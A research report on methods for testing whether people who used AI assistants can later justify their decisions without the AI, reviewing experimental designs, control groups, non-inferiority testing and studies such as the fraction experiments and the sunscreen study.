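# Measuring whether AI assistance preserves users' ability to justify their own decisions

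## What it means to be able to justify a decision

People now make many decisions with the help of AI systems. Clinicians read scans alongside software that suggests diagnoses, office workers ask chatbots to compare bids, and programmers accept code that AI agents wrote. Researchers have mostly studied whether these decisions are correct, how long they take and whether users like the tool. Fewer have studied whether users could defend their decisions afterwards without the AI.

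There is no standard test of whether people can justify their decisions, but researchers in several fields have built their own under different names. These tests all take place after the decision and check whether the person can do some or all of three things: give the reasons for the decision, name the alternatives and explain why they were rejected, and find errors in the decision or in what it was based on. In this report, the ability to justify a decision means being able to do all three, and a justification test is a test of any of them.

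Suppose an employee has to choose a supplier of cardboard boxes for a company that needs them within three weeks. Supplier A is the cheapest but takes six weeks. B takes two weeks and costs somewhat more. C takes one week and appears to cost the most. The employee uploads the three quotes to an AI assistant, reads its one-page comparison, agrees with its recommendation of B and places the order. The next day, when the employee no longer has the assistant open, a manager asks about the choice.

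An employee who can justify the choice will say that B looked like the cheapest supplier able to meet the deadline, that A would have been three weeks late, and that C would have been on time but more expensive. The manager then shows the employee the quotes and the assistant's comparison and asks whether anything is wrong. The comparison leaves out B's shipping charge, while C's price includes delivery. With shipping added, B costs more than C. The employee could give every reason for choosing B without noticing this error, so a test that covered only reasons would not detect that failure.

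Naming alternatives could be what makes it possible to find errors. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes business users who checked an AI's data analysis. In one task, the AI looked for the best way to raise sales but kept each input, such as advertising spend, within the range the company had tried before. Going beyond that range is an intuitive strategy that takes no technical knowledge to think of, yet every participant overlooked the restriction. One hypothesis in the paper is that users struggled to imagine that the AI could have done the analysis differently. The other is that they missed the AI's choice because it was in a paragraph of text and did not stand out.

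Fischer and Schraffenberger (2025), in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, come close to the same definition. For them a good decision is one for which the decision-maker can provide their own justified reasons, and getting there means weighing options, scrutinising assumptions and assessing consequences. "Their own" should not be read too strictly. If the assistant pointed out A's delivery time, and the employee can explain why six weeks rules A out, the employee has that reason, wherever it came from. (Whether the reasons people state are the ones that actually moved them is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

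### Four things that are easy to confuse with it

Much research on explainable AI (methods that show users why an AI system gave an output) tests whether users understand the system, which is different from understanding the decision. The employee might know in detail how a language model produces a summary but not know what B charges for shipping. Durán (2025) gives a starker example in *Beyond transparency*. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored 0.954 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The network relied on facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth. Durán argues that knowing this does not justify anyone in believing that a particular person is a criminal.

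An explanation of a system can still contain reasons for a decision. Durán also describes BenevolentAI, software that a research team used to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. A graph of its data links the drug baricitinib to three useful targets in the body, and other candidates such as fedratinib to only one of them. A researcher could cite those facts to justify choosing baricitinib over the other candidates without mentioning the software.

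Being able to justify one decision also differs from having learned how to make the next one. If the employee chooses a courier firm well a month later without AI, the employee has learned something about comparing bids, but this is weak evidence that the employee can defend the choice of B. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for programmers. Tests of learning look for skills that generalise, while tests of understanding look at whether people can reason about and work with their own code. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a fact-checking experiment with 961 people. Ten days after the first session, participants judged some claims they had seen before and some new ones. Answers on the old claims show whether participants remembered a particular correction, and answers on the new ones show whether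 they had learned a method of checking. Neither result establishes whether people can justify their verdicts, since someone can remember that a claim was false and forget why.

Being able to justify a decision is different from being right. An employee who picked C by rolling a die would have picked the best supplier but could give no reason for the choice. The employee who picked B has sensible reasons that rest on a wrong total. Recording only which supplier was picked would miss this difference, so researchers who care about justification score the reasons separately. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) had participants report illegal online content under the EU's Digital Services Act, with different forms of AI help, and explain their reasons. The researchers measured whether participants picked the right legal provision. Separately, coders rated the explanations on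 which elements they covered, how they handled proportionality, how deep the reasoning went and how good they were overall. Such ratings measure justification quality, which need not rise with accuracy. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students with a coding agent did better on the initial task but understood their own code less well.

People may also feel strongly that a decision is theirs. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, developed a 22-item scale for clinicians and medical students who work with diagnostic software. Respondents rate statements such as "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own". One item, about being "prepared to justify and defend my decisions" to an outside reviewer, comes very close to justification, but it records only whether respondents say they are willing. The employee might agree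 without hesitation and then find nothing to say about C.

The same difficulty affects the scale that Fischer and Schraffenberger propose, on which people would rate, among other things, whether they know the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Their definition of a good decision concerns people's abilities, but the scale would record people's beliefs about those abilities, which researchers call felt understanding. Part of the scale's appeal is that felt understanding is easy to measure.

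### Where the ability matters

Many decisions don't need to be justified, such as which supplier to buy cheap boxes from when any of the three would do. Being able to justify a decision matters most when someone else is entitled to an explanation. Fregosi and colleagues treat this ability as a professional requirement for clinicians, who must justify their diagnostic reasoning and take responsibility for what follows. An official who refuses a permit is in a similar position, because an applicant who is told only that the software advised against it has no reasons to dispute. In *Responsibility to Reflect*, Larson argues more generally that voters and representatives in a democracy owe each other reasons, and that when they cannot provide them, the voting, discussion and dissent that democracy depends on no longer work as they should.

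Being able to justify a decision also matters where a person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Fischer and Schraffenberger note that the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight, yet the studies they cite found that operators tend to accept incorrect recommendations. An overseer should show appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An employee who never looked at shipping charges has nothing to compare the assistant's total with and can overrule a wrong total only by luck. Balepur and colleagues make the same argument about code, where a missed error might delete a database. They add that programmers sometimes have to work without AI, during an outage or on confidential material, and that they have to explain their work to the people who take it over.

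These two uses require the ability at different times. A patient or an auditor may well ask for reasons days later, so the manager's questions the next day are reasonably realistic. But an overseer has to notice the missing shipping charge before the order goes out, so the employee's failure to find it the next day is only indirect evidence of what they could have noticed at the time.

### Whether a reliable tool is enough

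Philosophers disagree about whether people need to hold the reasons for their decisions at all. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks responsible thinkers do. According to de Regt's (2018) review of her book *True Enough*, she sees people as members of communities with shared standards. They answer for their opinions by giving reasons, and should accept only what they could advocate to the other members. Churina and colleagues apply Elgin's idea of epistemic agency, roughly being the source of one's own judgements, to AI. They argue that a system that gives users a verified conclusion, however accurate, replaces their judgement.

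Larson illustrates Elgin's position with two people who hold the same religious tenet and act on it in the same way. One grew up with it and cannot say what supports it. The other met it later in life, questioned it, discussed it with religious officials and can give considered reasons for it. The difference shows only when they are questioned, which is also the reason for testing people who used an AI. Being able to justify a decision does not require working everything out alone. In *Epistemic Ecology*, Elgin (2025) examines how people build practices, individually and collectively, that make up for their limitations and correct their mistakes.

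On the opposing view, a reliable tool can justify a decision even if the user does not know the reasons behind its output. This view draws on Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Grounds for trust* (2019) extends this idea to computer simulations, and Durán extends it to algorithms in general, under the name computational reliabilism. In Durán's working definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. The user need not know how the algorithm works. Durán compares it to a microscope, which people can trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, researchers have used it successfully, and a trained community can accept or reject what those researchers report seeing.

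If that is right, an employee with a reliable assistant was justified in choosing B, even if they could say nothing about A or C. Zagzebski, who writes about authority in general and not about AI, denies that such deference makes people less autonomous, because she thinks conscientious self-governance requires believing on authority. Her view has considerable merit, since few patients know why their doctor prescribed one antibiotic and not another, and it would be odd to call them all irresponsible.

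But on this view, a good accuracy score is not enough to make a tool reliable. Durán does not accept the face classifier as reliable, despite its score of 0.954, because developers can manufacture high accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Evidence of reliability must also come from sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a wider community. An office worker using a general-purpose chatbot will seldom have such evidence for the task at hand.

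The support that reliability gives is also defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), which applies computational reliabilism to teams of people and AI, describes this support as a reason to treat outputs as admissible inputs to action and further deliberation. Somebody has to notice when the support no longer holds. When B's invoice arrives with a shipping charge, an employee who knows that B won on price will see that the recommendation no longer stands, while one who knows only that the assistant recommended B will probably pay the invoice.

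Distinguishing being justified from being able to justify removes much of the dispute. Durán's theory is about when a belief has the right sort of backing, while a justification test is about what a person can say in support of a decision when asked. The employee who relied on a good assistant may have acted reasonably and still be unable to answer the manager's questions, which is a problem only to the extent that somebody needs the answers.

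### Where the tests come from

Researchers asking such questions can draw on three traditions. One is explainable AI, which has tests of what users learn from an explanation. For instance, one study reviewed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) compared which features users thought were important to a model before and after they saw an explanation of it.

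Educational assessment provides methods for writing questions, marking answers and testing what learners can still do once help is removed. Churina and colleagues model their ten-day follow-up on cognitive apprenticeship, a theory of teaching in which the teacher demonstrates a procedure, withdraws support and checks whether the learner can continue alone.

Program comprehension researchers study how programmers reason about code. Since at least the 1970s, they have asked people to recall code, and in later studies to trace, debug and extend it. According to Balepur and colleagues, most of this work used snippets the researchers had prepared. Studies of whether people understood their own code were rare because researchers often assumed that writing code helps people understand it, but that assumption is of little use when an agent writes the code.

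Evaluations of decision support have so far made limited use of these ideas. Fischer and Schraffenberger find that such evaluations focus on how accurate decisions are and how far the machine's recommendation shifts the final choice, usually by comparing decisions made with and without help. Fregosi and colleagues find much the same in clinical research, where trust and reliance are also common measures. The healthcare review lists typical measures such as the time people take, the percentage by which they shift their judgement after advice, and the number of times an explanation led them to change to a right or a wrong decision. For the box order, these measures would record how long the employee took, how far they moved towards the assistant's advice and whether they chose B, but not whether they could say what was wrong with A.

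## Setting up the study: the assisted task, the control group and the test without AI

To find out whether an AI assistant weakens people's ability to justify a decision, researchers have to compare people who used it with people who did not, when neither group has it. A complete study has six steps, though few studies include them all. Participants take a pretest, the researchers randomly assign them to work with or without the AI, and everyone does the task. The researchers then withdraw the AI, and both groups answer the same questions alone in an unaided follow-up. Everyone answers again days or weeks later.

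Researchers might study the box order by giving several hundred office workers the same three quotes and letting half of them use the assistant. The researchers would then close the assistant and ask everyone why they chose their supplier, why they rejected the others and whether any of the figures are wrong.

### The fraction experiments

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of withdrawing an AI. It reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked online through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. For the first 12, the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. They then removed the assistant without further warning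 (the instructions had told the AI group that it would be missing for some problems, but not which), and participants worked on the last three alone. The control group had no help at any point. Everyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

While the AI was available, the AI group solved more problems than the control group and skipped fewer. On the last three problems, without it, the AI group solved 57%, compared with 74% for the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%.

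Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose whom to analyse. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all. But people with the AI could pass this check by copying its answers. After this check and an attention check, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group but only 120 of 163 in the control group. The control group had probably lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group had kept its own.

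The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this with a pretest. Everyone did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people based on those answers and the attention check, which removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the pretest problems, and removed it when the AI group lost its assistant. Otherwise only the AI group's screen would have changed just before the test, and that disruption could have lowered that group's scores.

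With these changes, the gap was smaller but still present. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread). The AI group skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions, and the control group had a sidebar of reading tips. On the last three questions, the AI group answered 76% correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

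These experiments measure whether people can keep solving problems, mostly new ones, though one of the three fraction problems in the test repeated a problem from the assisted phase. No participant had to explain an answer or say where it might be wrong. A person can divide fractions correctly by flipping the second one and multiplying, without knowing why that works, so the results are at most indirect evidence about justification. Researchers can easily adapt the design to study justification by replacing the last three problems with questions about a decision the participants have just made.

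*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this in a study of 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants got an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, for instance at a cafeteria. They had to diagnose the problem from a short report and propose a solution, and half of them could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. The boss, who supposedly had not read their reply yet, then asked for the root cause. Everyone answered without the assistant, followed by two multiple-choice questions about the report. The AI group did no worse than the control group on this follow-up. Among participants with less education, the AI group did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations.

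### Pretest and random assignment

Without a pretest, researchers have no good way to exclude people who lack the basic skills, as the first fraction experiment showed. A pretest also lets them check whether the groups started out equal. In a study of justification, it should involve a different decision from the main task, because someone who has already explained why supplier A is too slow has worked out part of the justification. Asking for reasons in the pretest may also reveal to participants what the follow-up will be about.

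Without random assignment, researchers would have to compare people who chose to use the AI with people who chose not to. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower scores, because participants chose how to use the AI and may already have differed in skill. Their pretest scores were similar, but three easy problems cannot distinguish people who are good at fractions from people who are very good.

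Confidence is one possible cause of such a pattern. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave 704 people fraction problems, most of them with an AI assistant. Those who felt confident they could manage without AI asked it for complete answers much less often and did better on the later test. Some who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions from the start.

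Random assignment determines who has access to the AI, but people still decide whether to use it. In the group that had Maier and colleagues' assistant without extra feedback or rewards, 69% used it at least once, and 39% asked for at least one complete answer. If a third of a group never uses the AI, a loss of 0.3 standard deviations among the users will appear as a loss of only 0.2 across the whole group. Researchers should still compare the groups as assigned and report how many people used the tool.

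### What the control group works with

The most common control group works without AI. Comparing the two groups shows whether people who had the AI end up better or worse able to justify their decisions than people who worked alone, which might matter to an employer deciding whether to introduce an assistant. However, most people who make decisions at work have something to consult, even without AI.

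A control group with a search engine is closer to what the AI would replace. Stadler and colleagues compared students who used ChatGPT with students who used web search. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), programmers without a language model could use search engines, forums and any other online source. If the AI group does worse than this kind of control group, the AI leaves people less able to justify their decisions than ordinary research does. Keeping AI out of the control group is harder now that search engines often put an AI-written answer above the results.

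Other studies compare two kinds of AI. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the students without a coding agent had a chatbot. This comparison helps someone choose between the two tools, but it cannot show how much understanding students lose with either one compared with writing the code by hand. The chatbot users may have lost some understanding too.

*Beyond Access* (2026) shows how much the choice of control group can matter. Statistics students practised with no language model, with an unrestricted one or with one that guided them, and then took quizzes without help. On the fourth quiz, the guided group scored 23 points more than the group without a model and 16 points more than the unrestricted group. A study with only the two AI groups would have made unrestricted access look harmful, but the unrestricted group averaged about 7 points more than the students who had no model.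 That difference may be due to chance, because the groups were small and the estimates imprecise, but it is still a reason to be cautious about concluding that unrestricted access did harm.

The groups also differ in how long they spend on the task. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent 11.4 minutes on one task and students with it spent 5.9 minutes. If the AI group later remembers less, this may be because it spent about half as long with the material. That doesn't matter for deciding whether to allow the tool, because people use it to save time. But to test whether reading an AI's explanation is worse than working the problem out, both groups need to spend the same amount of time on the task.

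### Withdrawal and the follow-up questions

Researchers who skip the follow-up and judge people by the work they hand in may be measuring the AI's ability instead of the person's. About 64% of the people who used Cruces and colleagues' assistant pasted its text in full into their reply to the boss. Among participants who got a lot of help from it, those who spent little time on the task wrote equally good replies but scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation lower on the follow-up than those who spent longer. Participants chose their own pace, so this does not prove that hurrying caused the difference, but researchers could not have detected the difference from the replies alone.

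The test without AI should also withhold what the AI wrote. An employee who still has its one-page comparison can read the reasons for choosing B instead of recalling them. Whether employees get the source documents back depends on the question. They should be able to explain from memory why A was ruled out, but they need the quotes to find a missing shipping charge. Both groups must also be able to answer every question. People in a no-AI control group can't look for mistakes in a comparison they never saw, so a study with such a group has to put the mistake in a document that everyone sees.

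Online participants may keep using AI after the researchers have taken it away. Liu and colleagues could only ask people not to use it. Cruces and colleagues tracked whether participants left the page during the main task and saved their text every minute. In the control group, 31% left the page, and the researchers suspected 13% of using AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that since generative AI became available, students have spent less time on problems it can solve, but only when unsupervised. That study used supervised tests, where AI was forbidden, to measure what students had retained. Ideally, a justification test would be supervised in the same way.

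### Whether to announce the test

Researchers usually don't tell participants about the follow-up test until it begins, because people who expect questions prepare for them. Oertel and colleagues told programmers that the study was about code quality and efficiency. They did not mention the later task of finding errors in the code, so that participants wouldn't study the code more closely than they normally would. To support this choice, they cited *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021), which directly tested the effect of warning participants about a later test.

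Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head, such as a list or a screen, to reduce mental work. Grinschgl and colleagues had students copy patterns of pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so students could either memorise several pictures at once or keep looking back, which counted as offloading. In each of the three experiments, 172 students did this task and then tried to rebuild the patterns from memory.

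In the first experiment, the students didn't know they would be tested, and half of them had to wait two seconds whenever they looked back at the pattern. The students who had to wait looked back less and copied more slowly, but later put 7.1 of 12 pictures in the right place on average, against 5.9 for students who could look back instantly. In the second experiment, with eight pictures per pattern, the researchers warned half the students about the test. The warned students looked back less and remembered about one more picture per pattern. Students who could look back instantly remembered less than those who had to wait, whether or not they were warned.

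In the third experiment, half the students had to copy one picture at a time, the most offloading possible. Without a warning about the test, they placed only 1.8 of 12 pictures correctly, compared with 4.7 for students who could copy as they liked. With a warning, the figures were 4.2 and 5.2. Announcing the test therefore reduced the gap from 2.9 pictures to 1.0. Copying pictures is very different from choosing a supplier, but an announced test in an AI study could also make a tool look nearly harmless when it does considerable harm to people who are not expecting questions.

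The results with AI assistants loosely fit this. Maier and colleagues told participants at the start that a test without AI would follow, and found no significant loss. Cruces and colleagues told participants that their pay depended partly on follow-up questions, and also found no loss. Liu and colleagues did not tell participants when they would lose access to the AI, and found a loss. But Maier and colleagues' assistant also gave complete answers only when people explicitly asked for them, which the researchers think may explain why their result differs from earlier ones. None of the three teams varied the announcement.

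Announcing the test in advance is reasonable if the people under study would expect to explain their decisions anyway. A clinician who presents cases to colleagues every week would expect this, but an employee ordering boxes usually wouldn't. The best design would warn a random half of each group, to show both what people retain from ordinary use and what they can retain when they try.

A surprise test also works only if participants don't expect it. Across their three experiments, Grinschgl and colleagues replaced 60 students who had expected the memory test. Studies of AI should likewise ask participants at the end what they had expected.

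### Asking again later

An immediate follow-up shows what people can say while the task is fresh in their minds, but the two groups could forget at different speeds. Liu and colleagues tested people only right after removing the AI, and they say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, 55 students took a quiz about their code right after submitting it and again 48 hours later. The students without AI scored 53% on the first quiz and those with it scored 41%, and the gap was the same on the second. At the second quiz, 12 of the 29 students in the AI group could not recall a single line of their code, compared with one of the 26 others. So the AI group had taken in less to begin with, but did not forget faster.

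Answering questions helps people remember, so an early test can raise scores on a later one. The students without AI scored almost as well after two days (52%) as on the first day, and taking the first quiz may have helped. Researchers can avoid this by giving some participants only the later test. They also need to keep people from dropping out, because those who return after a delay, such as the ten days in the fact-checking experiment by Churina and colleagues, may be the more interested ones.

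### Showing that nothing was lost

An AI "preserves" people's ability to justify decisions if they lose none of it, or too little to matter. A difference that is not statistically significant is, on its own, very weak evidence of this, because a small study will often fail to detect a real loss. Researchers often rely on such evidence anyway, and medical researchers have long done the same. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded that two treatments were equivalent. In 59 of them, the claim of equivalence rested on a non-significant difference.

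A non-inferiority test is the right tool. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest loss they would consider important. They then have to show that the loss is smaller than the margin. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* gives this condition as C − T < M, where C is the control group's result, T is the result with the new service and M is the margin. To test it, researchers calculate a confidence interval for the loss, a range of values that fit the data. If the whole range lies below the margin, they can claim that no important loss occurred.

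Suppose the margin is 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the loss in the second fraction experiment. Researchers want an 80% chance of passing the test if the AI really makes no difference, and they use a 95% confidence interval. The number of people they need in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 392

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. The study therefore needs 784 people in total. At that size, the interval extends about 0.14 either side of the observed loss, so the study passes only if the observed loss is below 0.06. If the AI causes a small loss of 0.05, the researchers need about 700 people per group to keep an 80% chance of passing.

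Researchers can recruit somewhat fewer people if they accept a higher risk of wrongly declaring non-inferiority. *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* reports simulations in which using a two-sided 95% interval produced this error about 2.5% of the time. Researchers willing to accept 5% need about 310 people per group.

Most experiments that resemble a justification test have between 35 and 130 participants. With 130 people in two equal groups, researchers could expect to rule out only losses of about half a standard deviation or more. Designs in which each person works both with and without AI, such as Oertel and colleagues' experiment with 35 people, need fewer participants. If the same person's two scores correlate at 0.5, about 196 people are enough to rule out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations. Adjusting for a pretest also reduces the number needed,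 by roughly half if the pretest correlates at 0.7 with the follow-up.

Even Maier and colleagues' study was too small for this purpose. It compared 283 people with and without AI access, and those with access solved 62% of the test problems while those without solved 65%. The published averages and spreads give a loss of about 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.32 to a gain of about 0.14. The result is consistent with no loss, but also with a larger loss than Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

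Nobody has established what margin would be right for justification. *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that it should be the smallest difference that experts and patients consider important, whether a trial is looking for a difference or trying to rule one out. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 0.35 standard deviations for continuous outcomes, which would require only 128 people per group. It is hard to judge whether 0.35 is too large without knowing what it means in practice, so a margin such as "at most ten fewer people in a hundred can say why A was ruled out" would be easier to defend.

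A sloppy study is also more likely to show no loss. If people in the control group secretly use an AI, the two groups become more alike. Cruces and colleagues rightly say that this makes their estimate of the AI's benefit during the task conservative, but it could hide harm on the follow-up. A test that is too easy can hide harm too. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 77 medical interns had either ChatGPT-assisted or ordinary teaching. The two groups' exam scores were practically the same, but both were close to full marks, so the exam could hardly have revealed a difference.

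### Whose answers to score

If researchers score the reasons only of people who decided correctly, they no longer compare similar groups, even if they assigned everyone at random, because the AI changes who decides correctly. This restriction may seem fair because someone who chose the wrong supplier can hardly give a fully correct justification, so leaving such people out appears to separate justification from accuracy.

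Suppose 200 employees each choose a supplier, and half of them use an assistant that accounts for the shipping charge and recommends C. Of the 100 without the assistant, 40 choose C. Their reasons score an average of 8 points out of 10, and the other 60 employees' reasons average 3. Of the 100 with the assistant, 80 choose C. Forty of them would have chosen C anyway, and their reasons still average 8. The other 40 followed the recommendation and understood part of it, and their reasons average 4. The remaining 20 employees' reasons average 3.

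Forty people's reasons improved and nobody's got worse, so the average score over everyone rose from 5 to 5.4. But the average among those who chose correctly fell from 8 to 6, which could be mistaken for a serious loss.

An assistant that gives bad advice can create the opposite illusion, that it did no harm. If it recommends B, the employees who still choose C will mostly be those who checked the totals themselves, so their reasons will be excellent.

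Economists have a partial remedy called Lee bounds. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies it to a field experiment in which 63% of people in the control group handed in a document for one task, but only 45% of those in the treatment group did. The method removes people from the group with more results until the two proportions match. It removes the best scores in one calculation and the worst in another, then reports the range between the two results. In the supplier example, it would remove 40 of the 80 correct employees in the AI group, and the range would run from no loss to a loss of 4 points. The method also assumes that the AI changed people's decisions in only one direction, but real assistants turn some wrong decisions into right ones and some right ones into wrong ones.

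It is better to score everyone's reasons and report them alongside the decisions. Readers can then see how many people were right for good reasons, how many were right but could not say why, and how many, like the employee who chose B, reasoned sensibly from a wrong total. This requires a rubric that scorers can apply consistently to the reasons for a wrong choice.

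## Asking users to give their reasons

The most direct test of whether people can justify a decision is to take away the AI and the notes and ask them why they made it. They answer in their own words, in writing or aloud, and researchers score the answers. The question is open-ended because multiple-choice options would show people reasons they might never have thought of themselves.

Researchers can ask users several kinds of questions about a decision, and some are much easier than others to answer without understanding it. The weakest test is to ask users to recall what they wrote. Restating the reasons is harder, and explaining them to someone who doesn't know the case is harder still. The most demanding test is to ask users what would change their minds.

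### Recalling what one wrote

Suppose the employee who ordered the boxes also sent the manager a short note that the assistant had drafted. The next day, the employee might remember the sentence "B offers the best balance of cost and lead time" but neither the cost nor the lead time. A colleague might have forgotten every word of a similar note but still know that supplier A would have been three weeks late. A test of how well they recall the wording would favour the employee, although the colleague can better justify the choice.

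*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an essay-writing experiment that included such a test. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people, mostly students at universities around Boston, to write with GPT-4o, with a search engine or with no tools. Participants had 20 minutes to answer a question such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. An interviewer then asked them, among other things, to quote any sentence from their essay without looking at it.

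After the first session, none of the 18 people in the ChatGPT group quoted a sentence correctly, compared with 15 of 18 in the search engine group and 16 of 18 in the group without tools. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with such small groups. But participants returned for two more sessions, knowing that the question was coming. In the second session, 14 of the 18 ChatGPT users quoted correctly, and in the third 12 did, compared with 16 in each of the other groups both times. The first result therefore seems to show mainly that ChatGPT users had not paid attention to the wording. Anyone who expects the question can prepare by memorising one sentence.

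Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the study's small sample, its quoting test, and its recordings of brain activity, which don't bear on justification. On the quoting test, they say that the original paper does not explain in detail how the researchers matched quotations to the essays, and that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to remember. They also doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning, since understanding the meaning seems more relevant.

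The interviewers also asked participants to summarise the main points or arguments of their essays, which is much closer to a justification test. However, as Stanković and colleagues point out, the paper gives no results for this question.

The study is also weak evidence of lasting harm. In a fourth session, 18 participants returned and switched conditions. According to the results section of *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users, now writing without tools, quoted their new essay correctly. Only one of the nine who had switched to ChatGPT did. That would suggest that quoting depends on whether people have ChatGPT that day, not on whether they used it in earlier sessions. But according to the abstract, the people who switched to ChatGPT had better recall, and Stanković and colleagues found the same contradiction between the results and the discussion.

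### Restating the reasons

If the manager asks "Why B?", the employee has to give reasons. "It was the best overall" would get no credit because it doesn't say what made B better. "It was the cheapest that could arrive within three weeks" gives the two deciding factors, price and delivery time, although it relies on the wrong total.

*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) reports the clearest early experiment of this kind. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 91 students at a German university to advise a fictitious friend, Paul, on whether to use sunscreen with mineral nanoparticles. Paul had heard that the particles filter UV light without chemical agents that can cause allergies, protect the skin very well and have no known harmful side effects, but he still worried about his health. The researchers excluded students of medicine, pharmacy and biology, who might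 already have known the answer.

The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 47 to Google. Everyone had exactly 20 minutes for research. The students knew from the start that they would then have to write a recommendation and justify it without web pages, chats or notes. Two raters independently checked each answer for seven points:

- The risks are low, no risks are known, or the advantages predominate.
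- A coating on the particles could reduce the risk.
- There is a risk only when the skin is damaged.
- Sprays are risky because people could inhale the particles.
- The risks are high or uncertain.
- The advantage is only cosmetic.
- Paul could use a mineral sunscreen without nanoparticles.

The list came partly from experts on nanotechnology and partly from what the students had written. Each point counted once, so the maximum score was 7. The raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 would be perfect agreement).

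The ChatGPT group made 1.20 of these points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.77, and the Google group made 1.87, with a standard deviation of 1.10. To express the gap in standard deviations, one first combines the two groups' spreads:

√[(46 × 1.10² + 43 × 0.77²) / 89] ≈ 0.95

(1.87 − 1.20) / 0.95 ≈ 0.70

This difference is fairly large by the usual conventions, though with 91 people the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.1. In absolute terms, it is two-thirds of a point. Both groups did badly, and no student made more than four points. The scale partly explains the low scores, because the first and fifth points support opposite conclusions, and someone with a firm view would be unlikely to make both. However, students could earn the first point by repeating what Paul had already said about side effects. After 20 minutes of research with either tool, the typical student could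 offer Paul only one or two relevant considerations.

The two groups of students differed much less in their recommendations than in their reasons. In the ChatGPT group, 28 of 44 students were in favour of the sunscreen and 9 were against it. In the Google group, 24 of 47 were in favour and 15 against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recording only the recommendations would have given researchers little sign that the groups differed.

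Why did the ChatGPT group give fewer reasons? Stadler and colleagues think that the research was too easy. After the search and before the writing, the students rated their cognitive load, or mental effort, on scales from 1 to 7. The questionnaire distinguished three kinds:

| Kind of cognitive load | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Extraneous (from how the information is presented) | 3.00 | 3.96 |
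| Intrinsic (from the difficulty of the material) | 3.16 | 4.43 |
| Germane (from working the material into one's own knowledge) | 3.14 | 4.79 |

The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which splits the difference in reasons into a part that runs through germane load and a remainder. The part through germane load was 0.15 in standardised units (p = 0.020) and the remainder was 0.19 (p = 0.095). Because the remainder was not statistically significant, they call this full mediation, meaning that the difference in effort accounts for the whole gap. That claim is too strong, because the remainder is the larger part and a sample of 91 could easily fail to detect a real effect of that size. The study also did not randomly assign students to make more or less effort. In the paper's sample item for germane load, students rate how difficult it was to connect the central content, so a student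 might also have scored high because the web pages were confusing.

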